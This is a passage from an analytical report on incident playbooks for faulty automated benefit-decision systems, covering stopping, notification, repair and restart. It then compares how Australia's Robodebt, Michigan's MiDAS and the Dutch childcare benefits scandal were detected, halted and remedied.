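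EU product recalls are a good model for notifying people affected by an incident. Legal 500's *The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) In Practice* (2026) explains that a company must contact every affected customer it can identify, directly and without undue delay. If it cannot reach everyone, it must also publicise the recall. The notice must explain the hazard, what customers should do and what remedies they have. The remedy must be free.

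A benefits agency has claimants' addresses, so it should write to them rather than rely on a notice on its website. The letter should explain that an error may have affected their claim, that they need not pay or send anything for now, and when they will hear the result. Repair also means refunding what people have already paid because of the error and any resulting bank charges, and telling debt collectors to stop.

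### Finding the cause and restarting

If an update caused the problem, the technical lead and the vendor still need to know which change in the update was responsible. For example, if most of the claims that only the new version flagged come from people with two employers, the new version may be counting some wages twice.

The investigation also has to explain why nobody caught the fault in January. Running the new version on the agency's pre-launch test claims would have exposed it. Either the vendor did not announce the update or the contract manager skipped the test. These two failures need different remedies, and neither remedy involves the model.

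The conditions for restarting should be in the playbook before anyone is impatient to restart. The benefits agency could require:

1. an explanation of the fault that lets the vendor reproduce it
2. a pass on the 800 correct claims from the January and February samples
3. separate results for the minority group and for everyone else
4. a finished look-back for everyone who received a demand
5. the independent reviewer's written comments and the signature of the official who accepts the risk

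The pass mark for the second condition could be 54 wrong flags or fewer. A repaired version with a 5% wrong-flag rate would pass about 99 times in 100, and one still at 9% would pass only once or twice. The test is too small to catch a slight deterioration, since a version at 6% would pass about five times in six. The vendor must not see the correct answers, or it could adjust the model to fit them.

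For the first few months after the restart, caseworkers should fully recalculate every flag, while the monitoring team keeps drawing its 400 correct claims a month.

### The first hour, day, week and month

| When | Who | Action |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Head of the monitoring team | Starts the playbook, calls the incident lead and opens a written log |
| | Incident lead | Sets Level 2 and holds every letter and deduction that follows from a flag |
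| | Technical lead | Copies both versions, the data and the logs, and suspends deletion |
| First day | Technical lead | Runs the old version on the 800 sampled claims |
| | Contract manager | Tells the vendor and asks which other customers have the update |
| | Appeals manager | Extends every open deadline |
| First week | Incident lead | Writes to all 830 people who received a demand |
| | Head of the monitoring team | Compares flag rates between groups for the two months' 16,700 claims |
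| | Legal adviser | Decides with the vendor whether the incident is reportable |
| | Caseworkers' team leader | Moves all eight caseworkers to the look-back |
| First month | Caseworkers | Recalculate the demands, starting with people who are already repaying |
| | Vendor and technical lead | Find the cause and test a repair |
| | Independent reviewer | Rechecks a random sample of the recalculated claims |

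The legal adviser should not wait for the look-back to finish, because under Article 73 the vendor would have at most 15 days to report the incident, and by then the caseworkers will have recalculated only a fraction of the claims. Comparing flag rates between groups takes no recalculation, so the agency can know within the week whether the errors fell mainly on one group.

Eight caseworkers can recalculate about 530 claims a month if they do nothing else. At that pace, the 830 demands would take about seven weeks, and all 1,740 flags would take more than three months. Nobody would check new claims during that time. The old selection method found about 100 overpayments a month, so a seven-week pause would delay finding about 160. The agency can hire temporary staff or accept the delay, but it should not shorten the recalculations, because hurried checks let the wrong demands through.

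### When stopping does more harm than running

The alternative way of making a faulty system's decisions also has faults. When the benefits agency selected claims by hand, 5,300 of its 6,500 checks a year were unnecessary.

| Method | Needless checks a month | Overpayments found a month |
|---|---|---|
| Updated version | 735 | 133 |
| Old version | 408 | 133 |
| Manual selection | 442 | 100 |

Manual selection is clearly better than the faulty update on one of the two measures, because it troubles far fewer people whose claims are correct. It is slightly worse than the old version on both. Once tests have cleared the old version, rolling back to it is therefore better than staying on manual selection as a precaution.

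Switching off a faulty AI system can be dangerous in a hospital. In the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, about seven in every 100 sepsis patients had not received timely antibiotics and were identified by the model. If an update doubled the false alerts, switching the model off would spare doctors the extra alerts, but a hospital with 100 sepsis patients a month could lose an early warning for about seven of them. The hospital would do better to restore the previous version, or to keep the alerts running and warn staff about the fault until it can. The warning would matter even more if the fault made the model miss patients, because doctors might take the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

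An agency can switch off only part of some systems. If a model both approves and refuses claims, switching it off completely leaves everyone waiting for money. The agency could instead let approvals continue and send every refusal to a caseworker. Some people would receive money they are not entitled to, but the agency can usually bear that loss more easily than a claimant can bear a wrongful refusal.

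For each system, the playbook should record what staff will use instead and how often that method makes errors. M-25-21's order to discontinue systems "safely" is hard to follow without this information. Where an abrupt stop could injure someone, the plan needs a person on call at all hours who can decide how to respond. For most other systems, the incident lead should keep the system's outputs from taking effect if nobody answers the phone.

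### Rehearsals

In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the playbook talk through an invented incident while someone gives them new facts. The exercise takes an afternoon and exposes confusion about authority, for instance if two managers each think the other decides whether to stop the system. It doesn't test whether the off switch works, because nobody operates the system during the exercise.

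For that the agency needs a drill on a copy of the live system. The technical lead asks the vendor for a version with a deliberate fault, installs it in the copy and tells nobody on the monitoring team what is wrong. The organisers then time each step and compare it with the plan:

- how long it takes to reach the incident lead on a Friday evening
- whether any letter still leaves the test system after the stop
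- whether the old version starts and gives the same answers as before
- how long it takes to list everyone the model flagged between two dates, and what happened to each of them

Compiling the list of affected people is the step most likely to fail, because flags, decisions and letters are often stored in different databases. If matching them takes three weeks, 830 people will wait that long for a letter, and some will keep paying money they do not owe. A drill can also test the manual fallback by having caseworkers select a day's claims without the model, to check whether they still know how.

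The organisers should treat a slow or failed step like any other fault, by naming someone to fix it and setting a date. The agency should repeat the drill once a year, and sooner if it changes vendor or loses one of the people named in the plan.

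## How have past failures been found, stopped and repaired?

In the invented incident, the benefits agency stops its letters within an hour of the alarm. Three governments that wrongly demanded money from people took far longer to stop. Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment-fraud system and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal each harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and each repair took at least eight years.

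### Fixed rules and learned models

Robodebt was a fixed calculation with no learned model, so the US memorandum M-25-21 would not cover a system like it. MiDAS also seems to have worked mainly by fixed rules, which treated certain mismatches and missed deadlines as fraud. It is less clear whether a statistical model also helped select cases. The Dutch tax authority did use a learned model to choose which benefit applications to check, but much of the damage came from a legal rule that officials applied afterwards.

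The lessons apply to learned models because little of the harm depended on how the software reached its answer. All three governments treated a sign that something might be wrong as proof of a debt or fraud, and left the person to disprove it. The benefits agency would do the same if it sent a demand for every flag. Learned models are harder to review than fixed rules, because a lawyer can find the fault in a rule by reading it, while a model's errors are usually found only when someone measures them.

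### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019. The department spread the income in people's tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Anyone whose averaged income was higher had to explain the difference. If they did not, the department declared a debt and could take the money from their benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

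Suppose a student claims benefits for 13 fortnights while not working, then earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13, and reports all of this correctly. Averaged over the year, the A$26,000 on the tax record comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. An expert witness explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, don't have steady earnings.

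The method was also unlawful, because the legislation based benefits on what a person actually earned or received in each fortnight. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, raised this problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal in which they left out averaging and denied that legislation was needed. The cabinet approved the scheme as the main part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

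The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

Officials ignored or evaded several safeguards. By the end of 2016 the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, the Australian financial regulator. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, repeatedly rejected averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. Terry Carney, one of those members, testified that he lost his post after ruling against the government on Robodebt five times, according to The New Daily (2024).

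The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, also investigated Robodebt in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that the commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of six people referred to it over the scheme. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, said in her statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) that one of them, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, and that the other had misled officials who were preparing the 2015 cabinet submission.

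Two safeguards were missing. Nobody with the power to block the launch made sure the legal question was resolved, and no caseworker had to check when a person had earned the money before the department declared a debt. So when the person failed to explain the difference, no human was involved in the decision, even nominally.

The Australian government announced in November 2019 that it would stop using averages alone to raise debts under the Robodebt scheme. Claimants filed a class action the same month. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* dates the scheme's end to 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful. Either way, litigation forced the government to stop about five years after its own lawyers had raised the problem.

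The government could identify the victims from its own records of which debts rested on averaging. In 2020 it agreed to repay the A$751 million, and in 2022 it distributed about A$112 million more under a first settlement. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. Two members of the class challenged the settlement.

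On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia approved a new Robodebt settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, on top of the earlier payments. It includes A$475 million for compensation and up to A$60 million for administering the settlement. People who lost money to an unlawful debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving harm, or ask for an individual assessment, which could pay much more. The court expects the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028.

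This time people had to register, and about 125,000 did. Even if all of them qualify, they make up less than a third of the 433,000. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion the original package was supposed to save.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The state had cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan (2024). MiDAS took over deciding cases from staff, and for almost two years it made fraud findings on its own, some in cases dating back to 2007.

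In a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants said that MiDAS looked for mismatches between their records and their employers' and sent the claimant an online questionnaire. If the person did not reply within ten days, perhaps because they had stopped claiming and no longer logged in, they automatically became a fraud case. MiDAS could also spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over longer periods. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. In about a year, the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million.

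Neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire is evidence that someone meant to deceive. The legal fault was the lack of a hearing. The state made some people pay, or seized their tax refunds, without letting them present evidence in their defence, according to a court order quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

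MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of them and concluded that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That rate covers only the reviewed cases, but the agency has since said that the system's errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people.

The first warning is hard to date, but claimants and their supporters sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency ended fully automatic fraud findings on 7 August, according to Government Technology. Three days later, Michigan Public (2015) reported a growing number of critics, including Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a non-profit for unemployed workers. The earliest public challenges therefore came only a few months before the agency ended the practice, when most of the false accusations had probably already been made.

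The agency could have found the problem earlier by looking at the results of its own appeals. The state auditor found in 2016 that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That was a strong reason to check the findings nobody had appealed, although, like the 90% figure in the nH Predict case, it is not an error rate. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time.

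Stopping the automatic findings did not clear the people already accused. The 93% figure became public in December 2016, 16 months after they stopped. The agency reviewed its old fraud findings to identify victims and refunded the people whose findings it reversed.

Compensation took much longer. A state Supreme Court decision in 2019 reduced the number of people who could claim, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). In July 2022 the same court ruled that claimants could seek money from the state, as SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reports. The parties settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*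 (2024).

A little over 3,000 people share the settlement money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by the claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers. They are about one in 13 of those wrongly accused, and their shares come to at most about $6,700 each before legal fees.

The governor appointed Gray to run the agency in 2019, but its collection practices led to another case, which did not concern the MiDAS fraud findings. In May 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement over benefits paid during the pandemic, according to LegalReader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025). The agency had ordered people to repay before determining whether their protests or appeals were on time, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

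### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they qualified. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications to choose which new applications to check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model had discriminated by using whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator. The tax authority also investigated childcare agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped paying allowances to parents who used them.

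The larger fault was the tax authority's reading of the law. It treated the allowance as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the fees could lose the entire year's allowance. For example, if a parent received €12,000 and could not document €300 of their own contribution, the authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this reading.

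The authority reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from one family over eight benefit years, and only part of that was justified, according to *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, a report on the partisan Dutch news site De Dagelijkse Standaard about a court ruling of 25 November 2026. It took money from the mother's other benefits and, from 2017, also from her wages. She had €1,359 left of about €3,718 a month before tax.

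A lawyer for one group of parents began challenging the tax authority in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote that it had treated those parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority in a report on 232 families. Journalists and members of parliament kept pressing, and in October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parliamentary inquiry later found failures by the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021.

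People were involved at many stages, but often only nominally. An official checked the applications that the model rated as high-risk, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that this person received no explanation of the score. Other officials decided on reclaims and objections, and judges heard appeals. The process left no room to make the amount reclaimed proportionate to the mistake, and it included no test of whether the model treated people differently by nationality. The authority had the internal legal advice and the Ombudsman's report but did not act on them in time.

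Since then, parents have had to come forward themselves. By the end of 2025, 69,577 had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400.

Dutch officials gave each compensation application a quick first check, then a full assessment that used more records and the parent's own account. The first check missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch parliament. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after a negative first check. Roughly 43% of those who continued after a negative check turned out to be victims. If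 the same share of those who gave up were victims, almost 2,300 victims would have gone without compensation, though people with weak cases were probably more likely to drop out.

The repair had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including about €1.7 billion for this basic compensation. The rest covers things such as extra damages, debts, support and administration. The government has set aside €11.6 billion in total. Courts have set the repair organisation a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

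Palmen is now the minister responsible for the repair. She aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, but the foundation that handles many claims for extra damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needs to complete at least 675, according to Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*. Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* reports that by October she was expected to miss the target.

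The state's compensation bill may still grow. In the ruling of 25 November 2026, the Hague district court held the state liable to three children of the mother described above. The children had received only the fixed payments for children. The court treated the family as exceptional, so other children cannot automatically rely on the ruling.

### From first warning to repair

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
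|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | About 433,000 | About 40,000 | 43,753 parents recognised so far |
| First documented warning | Late 2014, government lawyers | April 2015, claimants' lawsuit | 2014, parents' lawyer; March 2017, internal legal adviser |
| Stop | November 2019 | August 2015, for automatic findings | October 2019, for the all-or-nothing rule |
| Warning to stop | About 5 years | About 4 months | About 5 years from the lawyer, 2 years 7 months from the adviser |
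| Who forced the stop | Claimants, through the courts | The agency acted while facing a lawsuit and public criticism | The highest administrative court, after pressure from parents, the press and parliament |
| Stop to repair | 8 years 8 months, if payments end in July 2028 | 8 years 5 months, to approval of the settlement | At least 8 years 2 months, and probably longer |

The first warning in each column is the earliest one clearly documented, and people who received wrongful demands must often have complained before that. The four months for MiDAS therefore do not show that Michigan responded quickly to complaints. When the lawsuit began, the system had already run for 18 of its 22 months without human review.

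Early warnings came from people who understood the law or were working on a client's case. Some of them were government employees in Australia and the Netherlands, but their knowledge did not help because they could only advise, and the officials who could stop the scheme had to deliver savings or defend decisions. An incident playbook gives someone the authority to stop collection while the legal dispute is unresolved. None of the three governments used such a power in time.

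Repair took longer than the harm itself in Australia and Michigan, partly because of litigation over who qualified and how much the state owed. Victims were also asked to register, prove their loss or tell their story, which added to the delay and left out people who never heard about the scheme or could not face the process. Quick fixed payments avoid much of this, but they pay someone who lost their home the same as someone with a minor loss. Australia now lets people choose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment. The Dutch minimum payment of €30,000 was meant to be fast, but it didn't settle the claims of people with larger losses.

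### Would a human reviewer have prevented the harm?

MiDAS offers the best support for the claim that a human reviewer would have prevented these failures, but even there human involvement seems to have reduced the errors without coming close to removing them. The software falsely accused about 20,000 people without any staff involvement. The agency also examined about 28,000 findings in which staff had been involved, and Government Technology reports that the error rate there was lower, though still significant. The comparison is imperfect because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random and may have sent them different kinds of claim.

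In Australia, whether a human reviewer would have caught the false debts depends on the reviewer's instructions. A caseworker told to check the averaging would have divided the same income by the same number of fortnights and confirmed the debt, while one told to obtain payslips would have found that many of the debts did not exist. Tribunal members rejected averaging when they applied the law to individual cases.

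If each case took two hours, as at the invented agency, checking 433,000 people would have taken 866,000 hours, enough work for about 125 caseworkers for as long as the scheme ran. Even at A$100 an hour, the checks would have cost under A$90 million, a small fraction of what Robodebt cost. But they would also have removed much of the money the government expected from the scheme, so the department had little incentive to do them.

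The Dutch case is the strongest evidence against the claim. Officials and judges took part at almost every stage, and the judges were independent, qualified and able to overturn a demand. They still upheld unfair demands because they accepted the tax authority's reading of the law. A reviewer who looks at one case at a time can correct a misapplied rule but usually can't correct the rule itself. Correcting the rule requires someone with the power to suspend it for everyone.

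### How typical are these cases?

These three cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often government systems fail, and they overstate how long a typical fault lasts. An agency that finds an error within a week and refunds 50 people does not usually face a public inquiry. The wrong scores in Allegheny County, for instance, are known mainly through a research paper.

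The known failures may also be the ones that were easier to expose. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch scandal involved demands for money, so victims had a letter, a sum to dispute and often a lawyer with a reason to help. A rejected job applicant has none of these, so a similar fault in a hiring tool could last longer without becoming a scandal. Courts and inquiries also obtained internal government documents, and they might never have seen the equivalent from a private company.

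All three systems checked claims for public benefits, and officials in Australia and Michigan were under pressure to save money. Benefits agencies therefore have good reason to study them closely, but a hospital or a bank would face different pressures. The features the systems share, such as making people disprove a debt, are not enough to predict disaster, because nobody has counted the systems with the same features that caused little harm.

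The Dutch Court of Audit's 2022 review is a broader sample, and six of the nine algorithms it examined fell short, but the auditors looked for risks and did not measure how many people were harmed. To estimate how often ordinary systems cause harm, auditors would have to pick deployments at random and recheck a sample of decisions in each, including those that nobody appealed.
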